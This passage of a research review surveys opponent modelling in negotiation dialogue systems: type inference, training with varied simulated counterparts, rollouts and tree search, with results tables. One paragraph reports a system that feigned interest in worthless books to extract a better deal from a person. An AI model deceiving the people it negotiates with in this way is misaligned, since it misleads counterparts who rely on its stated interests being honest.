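Most of these tests used programs as counterparts. The quiz players were recorded people, and OPPA also negotiated with live people, but the results of that trial show only the points each side won, not whether OPPA's predictions were right. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) looked for experiments that compare a forecast with a real person's response to an act chosen by the system or experimenter. They found two among the main evaluations of 113 works, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. They found none in any experiment in the 25 papers on language models. Their sample isn't representative of the field, and they found both experiments only through a targeted search, so the numbers don't show how rare such tests are overall.

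The requirement that someone select the act matters because a predictor trained on recorded conversations can misjudge the effect of a selected act. In Jiang and Wang's example, people tend to concede when they already expect to agree, so the predictor may learn that agreement follows concessions, even though conceding in a different situation would not bring agreement about. Transcripts can be used to estimate P(reply | history, act), the probability of a reply when a person chose the act for some reason. A system deciding what to say needs P(reply | history, do(act)), the probability when the system sets the act itself. The two are equal if the history includes everything that influenced both the act and the reply. OPPA's predictor faces this problem in both of its tasks because it learned from transcripts and then had to predict replies to the system's own drafts.

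Jiang and Wang propose a simple test. At one point in a negotiation with a person, the system chooses at random between conceding an item and repeating its offer with a reason. Beforehand, it records three forecasts of whether the person will accept: one from the conversation alone, one from the message alone and one from both. The experimenters score each forecast by its squared error, so a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the person accepts and 0.49 if not. The forecast from both sources must have a lower error than each of the other two. If it beats only the forecast from the conversation, the system may have learned that concessions work better on average but nothing about this person.

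Passing the test would not guarantee better negotiation. In one of the two experiments that met their standard, Mandel and colleagues' study of an educational game, forecasts of learners' responses improved while the policy chosen using those forecasts earned less reward.

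## Experiments that vary who the counterpart is

Each of OPPA's test partners was a program that followed one fixed policy. A deployed system meets unfamiliar counterparts, and a policy that works with one may fail with another. Researchers have therefore tested policies with counterparts not seen in training, then tried to improve the results by inferring the counterpart's type during the conversation and by training with a wider range of counterparts.

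### Trained with one user, tested with another

In *The Negotiation Dialogue Game* (Laroche and Genevay, 2017), a system and a simulated user try to agree on one option from a list, such as an appointment time. Each option has a random cost between 0 and 1 for each player, and an agreement is worth 1 to each. The system is fully cooperative, so its reward is the sum of both players' gains. A player can accept an option, refuse it and propose another, ask for a repetition or leave. The system misrecognises 30% of the user's proposals, and if it accepts an option the user did not propose, both players incur the costs without earning the 1 for agreement.

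Some users are deterministic and accept only their three or six favourite options, leaving if the system proposes the same option twice. Others accept any proposal with a fixed probability and otherwise propose something at random. The users also differ in how informative the speech recogniser's confidence scores are. For some, the scores clearly separate misheard from correctly heard speech, for others the two sets of scores are closer together, and for two users the scores give no indication of whether the system has misheard.

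Laroche and Genevay trained five policies, one with each of the first five users, and tested each policy with eight users. The figures are average discounted rewards.

| User | Confidence score | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: three favourites | uninformative | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2: three favourites | clear | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
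| 3: six favourites | clear | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 4: random, accepts 30% | clear | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 5: random, accepts 50% | clear | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 6: six favourites | closer together | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 7: six favourites | uninformative | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 8: random, accepts 30% | closer together | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

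Policies 4 and 5, which trained with random users, did badly with every deterministic user. A random user may accept an option on the second attempt, so training gave these policies no reason to avoid repeating an option, but deterministic users leave when one is repeated. Users 1 and 2 negotiate identically, yet one of the largest drops came when policy 2 was paired with user 1. It earned only 0.38, compared with 0.94 for policy 1, probably because it had learned to rely on a confidence score that is useless with user 1.

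Policy 1 scored at least 0.76 with each of the eight users and had the highest average, 0.92. It had trained without a usable confidence score, which presumably made it cautious, and this caution lowered its score with user 2 by 0.19. Identifying each user perfectly and picking the best of the five policies for them would raise the average to 1.07, about 16% above Policy 1. A policy trained with all eight users might have closed part of that gap, but Laroche and Genevay did not train one.

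The game is also simple. Laroche (2017), in *The Complex Negotiation Dialogue Game*, notes that the original game's best policies are "rather simple" and proposes a harder version in which each option has several features, such as a day and a time. He argues that negotiation requires adapting to the user, whereas form-filling depends little on who the user is. This is consistent with a medical dialogue result in *ATPO* (2026), where an assistant trained with one language model as the user did almost as well when a different, much larger model played the user.

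### Inferring the type during the conversation

Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, built a negotiator for CraigslistBargain that infers the counterpart's type as the conversation goes on. Before each act, it does the following:

1. A type identifier reads the dialogue acts so far and the wording of the counterpart's last message. It estimates which of seven types the counterpart belongs to, written z.
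2. For each act a that the system might perform, a generator suggests wordings w.
3. A response model predicts how a counterpart of type z would reply to each.
4. A value network estimates how much future reward each predicted next state s′ is worth.

OPPA predicted the reply to a single draft act, but this system makes a prediction for every candidate. The value of an act is its average over wordings and replies:

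W(a) = Σ G(w | s, a, z) Σ T(s′ | s, a, w, z) V(s′)

The first sum is over wordings and the second over next states. G is the probability that the generator chooses a wording, T is the response model's probability for a next state, and V is the value network's estimate. The system approximates the sums by sampling. It then combines W with π_RL, a policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning:

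π(a | s, z) ∝ π_RL(a | s) × exp(W(a) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the system rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature β sets how much the look-ahead counts. When β is large, the exponential is nearly the same for every act and the system follows the learned policy, but as β shrinks, even a slight advantage in W can outweigh that policy. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 10 and got the best results with 0.05, which makes the system rely heavily on the look-ahead.

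Consider the buyer of the television listed at $275, whose target is $192. A deal at $200 is worth about 0.8 to this buyer, and a deal at $215 about 0.45. Suppose that after a refusal the rest of the conversation is worth 0.1, and that the learned policy offers $200 with probability 0.2 and $215 with probability 0.8. The response model predicts that a cooperative seller would accept $200 with probability 0.6 and $215 with probability 0.8. Then

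W($200) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52
W($215) = 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38

With β = 0.05, the difference of 0.14 multiplies the odds of offering $200 by e^2.8, or about 16. The learned policy's odds of 1 to 4 become about 4 to 1, so the buyer offers $200 with a probability of 80%. With β = 1, the probability would be 22%. If the identifier instead classifies the seller as competitive, with a 0.1 probability of accepting $200 and a 0.5 probability of accepting $215, the values become 0.17 and 0.275. At β = 0.05, the buyer then offers $200 with a probability of 3%.

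The example also shows that the value network is limited by not taking the seller's type as input. It assigns a refusal a value of 0.1 with either seller, although a cooperative seller is more likely to concede later. The inferred type affects the predicted reply, but not the estimate of what happens after it.

Yang and colleagues call this version explicit. They also built an implicit version, in which a single network predicts the reply directly from the history and the last message. It has no identifier and needs no type labels.

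### Seven scripted types

The counterparts in the test were seven variants of one program, which had learned to negotiate from human conversations. Yang and colleagues gave each variant its own rule for changing its price as the conversation went on. The most aggressive variant never changed its price. The cooperative variant started from the midpoint and gradually conceded, while the competitive variant started from its own target and conceded more slowly. The others fell between the extremes.

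Each type also has its own vocabulary. The competitive type uses words like "unfortunately" more often, and the cooperative type uses words like "great" more often. Yang and colleagues built in these differences, which the identifier can use to tell the types apart, but people are unlikely to reveal their strategies so regularly.

Each system took part in 4,352 negotiations, about 630 with each type of counterpart. In the table, utility is the system's share of the range between the two sides' target prices, with failures counted as 0. The reward also subtracts 0.5 for each failure.

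| System | Agreement, cooperative | Agreement, competitive | Agreement, all seven | Utility, all seven | Reward, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| With implicit types | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| With explicit types | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The abstract reports a 20% higher agreement rate, which is the relative increase from 0.47 to 0.56, or nine percentage points. The implicit version gained only one point. Yang and colleagues write that the implicit version beat the baselines on agreement with every population, but with competitive counterparts it reached agreement less often than the learned policy alone (0.34 against 0.42). With 630 negotiations, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, though chance could easily explain the explicit version's two-point gain with the same counterparts.

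The two versions earned almost equal reward. The explicit one made more deals but on worse terms, averaging a utility of 0.84 per deal compared with 0.92 for the implicit one. Nearly all of the improvement in reward over the learned policy therefore came without type labels.

The identifier was also slow to become accurate. Its accuracy averaged 43.8%, compared with 14% for guessing, and passed 69% only after six counterpart turns. The explicit system's conversations averaged about 12 turns, or six for each side, so the identifier became fairly reliable about when a typical conversation ended. Earlier estimates may still have been useful, since confusing two similar types does little harm.

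The comparison also favours the explicit version because it had type labels in training. The learned policy had trained only against itself, so the seven types were new to it. Some of the explicit version's advantage may come from practice with these counterparts rather than from identifying them during the conversation. Yang and colleagues would have needed to train an ordinary policy with all seven types and no identifier to find out.

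### Training with many counterparts

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Strength Lies in Differences!*, began by testing PPDPP, an earlier system in which a small trained network chooses a strategy and a language model puts it into words. PPDPP had trained with a single simulated user, and they tested it with 300, each a language model with an assigned personality, decision-making style and list of ways to resist persuasion. As a buyer, it reached a deal with 78% of the users who had a "behavioral" decision style but only 31% of the neurotic ones.

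Zhang, Huang and colleagues' own system, TRIP, trains with 40 simulated users, whereas PPDPP trains with one. TRIP also uses a language model to infer what the user wants, such as a target price, and what the user will probably do next. The strategy network receives these inferences along with the conversation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested TRIP with each of these two features removed. PPDPP has neither feature, so it roughly stands in for TRIP with both removed. The buyer's share is 0 for a deal at the seller's target price, 1 for a deal at the buyer's target price, and 0 if the negotiation fails.

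| Simulated users in training | Infers user's aims | Price deals (%) | Buyer's share | Successful charity appeals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PPDPP) | No | 58.6 | 0.31 | 32.3 |
| 1 | Yes | 57.7 | 0.35 | 44.0 |
| 40 | No | 69.9 | 0.39 | 51.3 |
| 40 (TRIP) | Yes | 68.9 | 0.41 | 55.3 |

Training with a variety of users helped more than inference on every measure. Inference also became less useful as training became more varied. It raised the success of charity appeals by 12 points when the system had trained with one user, but by only four when it had trained with 40. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write that inference adds 12 points in the full system, but their table shows a gain of four. In price negotiation, inference slightly improved the buyer's terms but did not increase the number of deals.

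TRIP's inferences, like OPPA's predictions, are based on information the policy already has, so a network trained with many kinds of user can learn to make many of the same inferences itself.

Training with several users slowed learning at first. These systems lagged behind PPDPP for the first 400 conversations and overtook it after about 500. In price negotiation, PPDPP began to get worse after about 600 conversations, which suggests it was becoming too specialised. The number of users also mattered. Without inference, a system trained with ten personalities succeeded in 47.0% of charity appeals, compared with 51.3% for one trained with 40 users.

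The 300 test users came from the same 20 combinations of personality and decision-making style as the training users. The systems trained with 40 users had therefore practised on users similar to the test users, and their advantage might be smaller with people who fit none of these combinations.

TRIP's successors put more weight on inferring what the user is like. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) criticises TRIP for ignoring the user's personality when predicting what the user will do. Its system, UDP, infers a user profile and updates it during the conversation. *UP-NRPA* (2026) reports that UDP clearly outperformed TRIP, and goes further by planning each conversation around an inferred portrait of the user. But these systems also differ from TRIP in other ways, so a higher score alone does not show that the profile was responsible.

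Giving one model many personalities may also miss differences between models. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gave several language models the same personality and instructions, and some were much stricter users than others. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, two small untrained agents had acceptance rates close to zero. Training still improved both agents with all six simulated users they had not trained with.

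The quality of a single training partner also matters. Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS, a user simulator that learned from human conversations, and used it instead of GPT-5.5 to play the user in an agent's training. The agent's average score with nine other user models rose from 26.1 to 29.5, with gains on all nine.

### Hard bargaining learned from one seller

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer with a single seller, and the buyer did well with several others. The results for TRIP, by contrast, suggest that a system trained with one counterpart should struggle with new ones. The buyer was a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and a program blocked any offer below the seller's cost. The researchers explicitly treated the seller as part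 of the environment, and the buyer had no opponent model, but it read the whole conversation, so it could in principle adapt to the seller.

A reward is verifiable when a program can calculate it from the outcome, without asking a person or another model for a judgement. For a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, the reward here was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The buyer earned 0 for a failed negotiation and −1 for offering more than its budget. In one test, it had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It offered $10, $25 and then $30, which the seller accepted, for a reward of 26 / 32.76, or about 0.79. Before training, the same model had opened at $50 and paid the full $56, for a reward of 0.

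The buyer first learned that low opening offers led to cheaper deals, and it lowered them so far that sellers often walked away. It then raised its opening offers for a while. Later it lowered them again, but by then it had become better at keeping the seller talking, and it still reached a deal in about 90% of negotiations.

The strongest of the larger models in the comparison was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for this task. These are the average rewards of the two buyers on products that the trained one had not seen:

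| Seller | Trained 30B buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The average rewards reported with GPT-5.4 as the seller seem too high. For both buyers, they equal the average share in completed deals, which cannot be right if failed negotiations earn 0. The trained buyer closed 75% of these negotiations and GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%, so their average rewards should be about 0.31 and 0.17, which still puts the trained buyer clearly ahead.

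The three hostile sellers were the training seller with an extra paragraph of instructions, such as to beg or to refuse almost every offer, so GPT-5.4 was the only seller built on a different model. The trained buyer closed 92% of negotiations with the training seller but only 75% with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer closed about 91% with both. We would expect this if the trained buyer bargains hard with everyone and some sellers refuse its terms. A low opening offer and slow concessions work with many kinds of seller, so the buyer can succeed with unfamiliar sellers without identifying them. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test whether an opponent model would have improved the results further.

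Reinforcement learning with a fixed opponent and a calculated reward does not always work this well. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate another model's negotiations, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which they kept fixed to avoid the problems of joint learning.

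When the 8-billion-parameter model bought from GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the available gains from 22.4% to 40.8%, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to 20.4%. With o3-mini, a seller not used in training, the share rose from 11.2% to 36.1% and then fell to 11.6%. Because the drop also occurred with an unfamiliar seller, overfitting to GPT-4.1 is not a good explanation for it.

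Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was the same for walking away as for accepting a loss. Only a profitable deal could receive more, so the model learned to close deals. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the buyer of Liu, Chen and colleagues also received no reward for walking away, yet it learned to hold out for better terms. Bergemann and colleagues recommend training with a range of opponents and adding an explicit penalty for deals at a loss. The 30-billion-parameter buyer had a similar penalty for exceeding its budget.

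### Finding the richest buyer

In some negotiations, knowing who the counterpart is matters more than general toughness. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a seller to negotiate with three buyers in separate conversations. The buyers have low, medium and high budgets, but the seller does not know which is which and can send only seven messages in total. Every buyer opens at 25–30% of the list price, so the first offers reveal almost nothing about their budgets. The buyers are copies of a frozen model that the team had earlier trained to bargain.

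The seller has no type identifier or labels, and its reward depends on its profit, but it learned to test buyers by demanding the full list price and seeing who raised their bid. For an item listed at $34.99 that cost the seller $18.75, the buyer with the highest budget went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

The trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning made 38.2% of its deals with that buyer, although it contacted more buyers on average, and the untrained version of the seller made 57.1%. A system can therefore learn to infer a hidden type with profit as its only training signal. The seller could also act in ways that made buyers reveal their types, whereas an identifier like the one in Yang and colleagues' system only interprets what the counterpart says.

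The skill carried over only partly to a more varied market. Liu, Chen and colleagues next used five buyers taken from three stages of the earlier training. The buyers had random budgets and chose their own opening offers. The trained seller's share of deals with the richest buyer fell to 70.7%. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning reached 69.1%, although it usually spoke to just one buyer. Picking the highest opening offer was now a good strategy, since that offer came from the richest buyer 63.7% of the time.

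Random budgets can lie close together, which makes the richest buyer harder to find but less important to the seller's profit. The trained seller still earned the highest average reward, 0.54, followed by GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning at 0.40. It closed fewer deals than GPT-5.1 (71% vs. 95%) but captured more of the possible profit on each deal it closed (77% vs. 42%). With these less familiar buyers, its advantage came mainly from the prices it obtained rather than from finding the right buyer.

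## Experiments that simulate the counterpart before each turn

Predicting the next reply is of limited use in a negotiation, because the score depends on how the conversation ends. Before each turn, a system can instead draft several utterances, use rollouts to simulate the rest of the dialogue after each one, and choose the one with the best average result. An opponent model generates the counterpart's replies throughout each rollout, so its errors can build up over many turns.

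### Fifty imagined endings

Lewis and colleagues introduced dialogue rollouts in a task where two speakers divide books, hats and balls. They first trained their network to imitate people, using two examples from each human conversation, one from each speaker's side. Each example contained the dialogue, the final division and that speaker's values for the items, so the network also learned to work out from a finished dialogue who gets what.

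Because the network predicts both speakers' words, it can carry on a conversation by itself. On each turn, the system does the following:

1. It samples ten candidate messages from the network.
2. After each candidate, the network writes both sides of the conversation to the end, five times over.
3. For each ending, the system finds the most likely division and multiplies its own points by the probability of that division.
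4. It averages the five results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

The multiplication penalises unclear agreements, which risk a score of zero. An ending worth 8 points counts as 4.8 if the system assigns a 60% probability to its reading of what the two sides agreed.

Lewis and colleagues also improved the network with reinforcement learning against the frozen imitator. Each update made the words the system had written in a dialogue more likely if the dialogue scored above the running average, and less likely otherwise. After every four of these updates, they gave the network one step of ordinary imitation training to keep its language close to human usage.

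They tested four versions against the imitator and with people, who believed they were negotiating with another person. Scores are out of 10, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

| System | Score against imitator | Agreement with imitator (%) | Score with people | People's score | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3 |
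| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2 |

Against a system that only imitated people, reinforcement learning and rollouts each improved scores, and combining them worked best. Against people, the combined system outscored its partners by 4.6 to 4.2, which Lewis and colleagues present as a success. But the imitation-only system earned slightly more against people, 4.7, so the combined system's lead came from its partners scoring less. The combined system scored high when it reached a deal, averaging 8.0 points, but 43% of its negotiations ended without one. Only the system that used rollouts without reinforcement learning outscored the imitation-only system against people, by half a point. In the original human dialogues, people averaged 6.0 points each and reached agreement 80.1% of the time.

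### When the imagined partner gives in too easily

The imitator, which was both the training partner and the basis for the simulated partner in the rollouts, compromises too readily. Repeating a demand in new words works well against it, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

Suppose the system gets 10 points if its partner gives in to a demand for everything valuable, and 7 if the partner accepts a compromise. The imagined partner gives in 90% of the time and accepts the compromise 95% of the time, so holding out appears to be worth 9 points on average and compromising 6.65. If a real person gives in only half the time, holding out is worth 5. The system still holds out because its rollouts contain only the imagined partner, and running more of them would just make the estimate of the wrong probability more precise.

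Using few rollouts causes a separate problem, because a weak candidate with lucky rollouts can beat a better one. If ten candidates each have an even chance of earning 10 points or nothing, each is worth 5. But with five rollouts per candidate, the highest of the ten averages is expected to be about 8.3.

The rollouts also mispredicted the effect of particular words. The combined system often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from human dialogues that little bargaining follows "I agree". As with the concessions in Jiang and Wang's example, people in those dialogues said it because they were already about to settle.

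Hard bargaining did sometimes work. In one negotiation, only the two hats were worth points to the system, at 5 each. It first asked for everything except the ball, feigning interest in the books although no one had programmed it to do so, and the person refused. It then offered to give up the books as well, the person accepted, and the system scored 10 to the person's 6.

### Planning with a belief about the counterpart's values

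In these rollouts, the network knows only its own side's values, so the imagined partner has no definite values of its own. Jang, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning and Learning for Goal-Oriented Dialogues*, gave it some. Each of the three kinds of item can be worth 0 to 10, which makes 11³, or 1,331, possible sets of values. The system starts by treating them all as equally likely and updates its belief after each message using Bayes' rule:

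P(g | h) ∝ P(g) × p(h | g)

Here g is a set of values, h is the conversation so far, and p(h | g) is the probability, computed by the imitation network, that a counterpart with those values would have written its side of the conversation. For example, suppose a counterpart who values the hats highly would write "I need the hats" with probability 0.3, and one who does not would write it with probability 0.05. If the odds that the counterpart values the hats highly were even before this message, they are 6 to 1 after it.

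The update relies on people asking for what they want, as they mostly did in the human dialogues. A negotiator who, like the one above, feigned interest in worthless books would shift the belief in the wrong direction.

Jang and colleagues also replaced simple rollouts with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each of 300 simulations draws one set of values from the belief and gives them to the imagined counterpart until the end. Candidates do not all get the same number of simulations. The next one to try is the candidate x with the highest value of

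Q(h, x) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, x))

where Q(h, x) is the candidate's average reward so far, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, N(h, x) is the number that tried x, and c is 5. After 60 simulations, a candidate that has averaged 7 over 40 tries gets 8.6, and one that has averaged 6 over five tries gets 10.5. The search tries the second one next, because five tries say little about it.

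The search applies the same rule to the system's later messages, so it can plan a different follow-up for each reply. In simple rollouts, the network writes the later turns as usual.

The counterpart in the main test was again the imitator. Each average comes from 12,258 dialogues.

| Planning method | System's score | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 85.4 |
| Simple rollouts | 6.88 | 90.5 |
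| Tree search, counterpart assumed to share the system's values | 8.14 | 99.4 |
| Tree search, counterpart's values drawn at random | 8.29 | 99.6 |
| Tree search, values drawn from the updated belief | 8.54 | 99.8 |

The full method scored 1.66 points more than simple rollouts, and 1.26 of those came with tree search alone. Some of that gain may be due to extra computation, since the rollout method of Lewis and colleagues used only 50 simulations per turn. Another 0.15 points came from considering many possible sets of values, and 0.25 from learning during the conversation which sets were likely. These gains are small, but probably real given the large number of dialogues.

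These results also come from nearly ideal conditions. The imitator played the counterpart, and the planner used the same kind of network to simulate it, so the main unknown was the counterpart's values. Yet the belief gave the planner little advantage over a system without one. Yarats and Lewis had already reached 8.41 with rollouts, using their network that selects what to say before how to say it.

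Jang and colleagues then used the planner to produce training data. They trained the network to imitate the planner's side of its dialogues, planned again with the improved network, and repeated this for five rounds. The network then scored 8.57 without planning, about the same as the first planner. A system can therefore simulate the counterpart only during training and respond immediately once trained.

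In a trial with 30 people and 150 dialogues per system, this network scored 7.43 points, compared with 4.91 for one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. People also rated its language higher, at 4.70 out of 5 against 2.55. The other network wrote lines such as "I would like the hat, you can have, we deal", so it may have scored lower partly because people did not understand it. The trial did not include a network trained by a planner without the belief, so it does not show whether inferring people's values helped.

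### Imitating one counterpart from past negotiations

These systems simulate a typical person, but a system that meets the same counterpart repeatedly can simulate that counterpart instead. Liu and colleagues, who adapted fictitious play to conversation, do this without retraining any model. They give a language model the rules of the game and the record of earlier negotiations. This opponent model first summarises how the counterpart tends to behave, then predicts the counterpart's next message.

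On each turn, the system does the following:

1. The acting model lists five different strategies, such as tit-for-tat or a fair split, and writes a message and an offer for each.
2. After each candidate, the acting model and the opponent model negotiate with each other until the end.
3. The system sends the candidate that led to the highest simulated reward.

The prompt tells the opponent model to assume the best outcome for the system whenever it is unsure. This resembles the error that hurt the earlier rollouts with people, but it is useful in repeated negotiations. Suppose a buyer has never offered less than 50. An optimistic model predicts that the seller would take 46, so the buyer tries it, and the seller's answer goes into the record. With a pessimistic model, the buyer would never try 46. If the seller negotiates only once, the buyer takes the risk of the low offer without getting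 to use the result.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in two games, each lasting up to ten turns. In the first, an item costs the seller 43 and the buyer can spend 63, so a deal leaves 20 points to share. In the second, the two sides trade two resources, and the one that is worth less to one side is worth more to the other. Each side starts with 25 units of the resource it values at 0.5 per unit and five units of the one it values at 2.5. If each side gives its 25 units for the other's 25, the value of its holdings rises from 25 to 75.

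The counterpart was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also read the record. The acting models were Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. The figures below show how much each method added to the acting model's average reward over ten runs. "Ranking only" means that a model ranked the candidates without simulating any dialogue. "One response" means that the acting model simulated all the dialogues in a single chain of thought. "Similar candidates" means that the system simulated the counterpart but did not ask for distinct strategies.

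| Model and role | Ranking only | One response | Similar candidates | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, buyer | 0.68 | 0.04 | −1.16 | 3.02 |
| Claude, seller | 2.06 | 1.36 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| Claude, exchange, moving first | 20.69 | 16.76 | 28.00 | 30.65 |
| Claude, exchange, moving second | 1.56 | −11.15 | 0.19 | 1.92 |
| Qwen, buyer | 4.06 | 2.58 | 1.60 | 10.04 |
| Qwen, seller | 18.10 | 11.12 | 11.62 | 18.54 |
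| Qwen, exchange, moving first | −0.05 | −4.54 | 1.95 | 8.95 |
| Qwen, exchange, moving second | 24.66 | 9.17 | 26.14 | 29.65 |
| Llama, buyer | −1.82 | 0.30 | −1.78 | 4.80 |
| Llama, seller | 10.64 | 5.28 | −1.28 | 14.74 |
| Llama, exchange, moving first | −3.84 | −16.26 | 5.95 | 13.27 |
| Llama, exchange, moving second | 9.55 | 10.34 | 7.92 | 6.08 |

The full method came first in 11 of the 12 rows, but some of the margins are tiny. For example, Claude's 2.80 as a seller is only 0.02 ahead of the next-best method, and its reported uncertainty is about 2 points. The exception is Llama moving second in the exchange game, where the uncertainty is 5 to 6 points, so chance could explain that order too. The advantage is much clearer for Qwen as a buyer, which gained 10.04 with the full method and 4.06 with ranking only, with an uncertainty of about 2 points on each.

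As a seller, Qwen gained almost as many points from ranking alone (18.10) as from the full method (18.54). A seller can earn at most 20 points unless the buyer overspends, so Qwen must have been earning less than 1.5 on average without help. Most of its gain reflects this low starting point, which choosing among five offers was enough to correct.

The choice of candidates mattered as much as the simulation, because an accurate forecast is of little use when every option is nearly the same offer. With similar candidates, simulating the counterpart gained the Qwen buyer only 1.60 points, and the Llama seller did worse than with no method.

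The method also came first in all six comparisons where Gemini was the acting model and Claude, Qwen or Llama was the counterpart, with gains of 4.07 to 6.94. It still did well in another test, where the counterpart's private price limit changed with every negotiation. Memorising one good price would not have been enough there, so the method must have learned something about how the counterpart bargains.

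### Accuracy, two simulators and cost

To check whether the opponent model improved with experience, Liu and colleagues also had the real counterpart play out the candidates. They then compared the candidate that did best with the one the opponent model had ranked highest. The two matched more often as the record grew. This test is more useful than comparing the wording of predicted and actual replies, because it counts only the errors that change the choice.

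When both sides used the method in the exchange game, their combined holdings were worth more than when only one side or neither did. In the price game, every deal splits the same 20 points, so the method can raise the joint total only by preventing failed negotiations.

The gains required a lot of computation. The next table gives the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) used with the method, as a multiple of the number used without it.

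| Acting model | Tokens, 4 candidates | Gain | Tokens, 10 candidates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11× | 12.1 | 29× | 12.7 |
| Claude | 13× | 4.7 | 26× | 6.5 |
| Qwen | 9× | 10.7 | 23× | 10.1 |
| Llama | 5.5× | 8.8 | 13× | 14.6 |

Increasing the number of candidates from four to ten more than doubled the cost and improved results little except with Llama, whose results also varied a lot between runs. The simulations can run in parallel, so adding candidates need not lengthen the wait, but each simulated dialogue must still be generated turn by turn before the system can reply.

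A system could also run the whole procedure at each simulated turn to find better follow-ups. With a perfect opponent model, adding more levels of simulation in this way would lead towards a best response. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels, so Liu and colleagues mostly used one.

### One model writing both sides

In the simpler one-response version, a single model lists the strategies, writes both sides of every simulated dialogue and reports the rewards in one long chain of thought. This version came last of the four methods in seven of the 12 rows above. It did better with Gemini as the acting model, where it came second of five methods in five of the six comparisons but never matched the full method.

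Liu and colleagues did not test why, but an earlier experiment suggests one reason. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared dialogues written entirely by one language model with dialogues between two separate agents, each of which knew only its own character's goals and secrets. They used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which are much weaker than current models. In bargaining scenes, the characters written by one model always reached a deal, but the separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

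In a third condition, the agents were still separate but could see each other's goals and secrets. They matched the single author in a cooperative task, finding a mutual friend, but not in bargaining. Access to private information therefore explains only part of the difference, and the single author also seems to have steered its characters towards agreement.

A negotiator that writes its own simulations in this way would overestimate how often it would reach a deal, like the system whose simulated partner gave in too easily. It also writes the counterpart's lines with access to its own price limit and plans, whereas a separate opponent model uses the rules and the dialogue history. The negotiator must report the reward for each simulated dialogue itself, and it could make mistakes about what each side won.

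### Longer negotiations with delayed results

In the games described so far, each negotiation takes a few turns and the sides learn their scores immediately. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) presents a harder test in which six countries trade for 20 simulated quarters. Once a year, pairs of countries can bargain over tariffs and market shares for up to 50 rounds. A program then checks the signed terms and calculates how much of the promised trade each exporter can deliver. A country's final score, out of 100, combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and progress towards its import and export targets.

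Reaching agreement was a poor guide to success in TradeWar. A language model told to reason step by step reached agreement in 75% of negotiations but scored only 57.1. TACTIC, the agent that Kong and colleagues designed for the game, agreed 85% of the time and scored 68.8. TACTIC keeps a short profile of how trustworthy, predictable and ready to concede each counterpart is, and uses fixed rules to update it based on what the counterpart signs and delivers. It also stores past deals with their results and writes itself lessons from them. It does not simulate dialogues, so TradeWar tests adaptation from experience rather than rollouts.

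Over 20 games in a row, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. The score of a version with no memory between games also rose, from 58.4 to 65.2. That version could not have learned from earlier games, so about 7 of TACTIC's 15 points probably have another cause, such as easier games late in the sequence or chance. The remaining 8 points are a better estimate of the gain from memory.

Some of what it remembered concerned the economy rather than the counterpart. In one case, a country unsuccessfully asked its partner to take a larger share of its vehicles. At the next yearly negotiation, it asked instead for a small increase in machinery and a tariff cut. The unmet part of its machinery export target fell from 22% to 9%.

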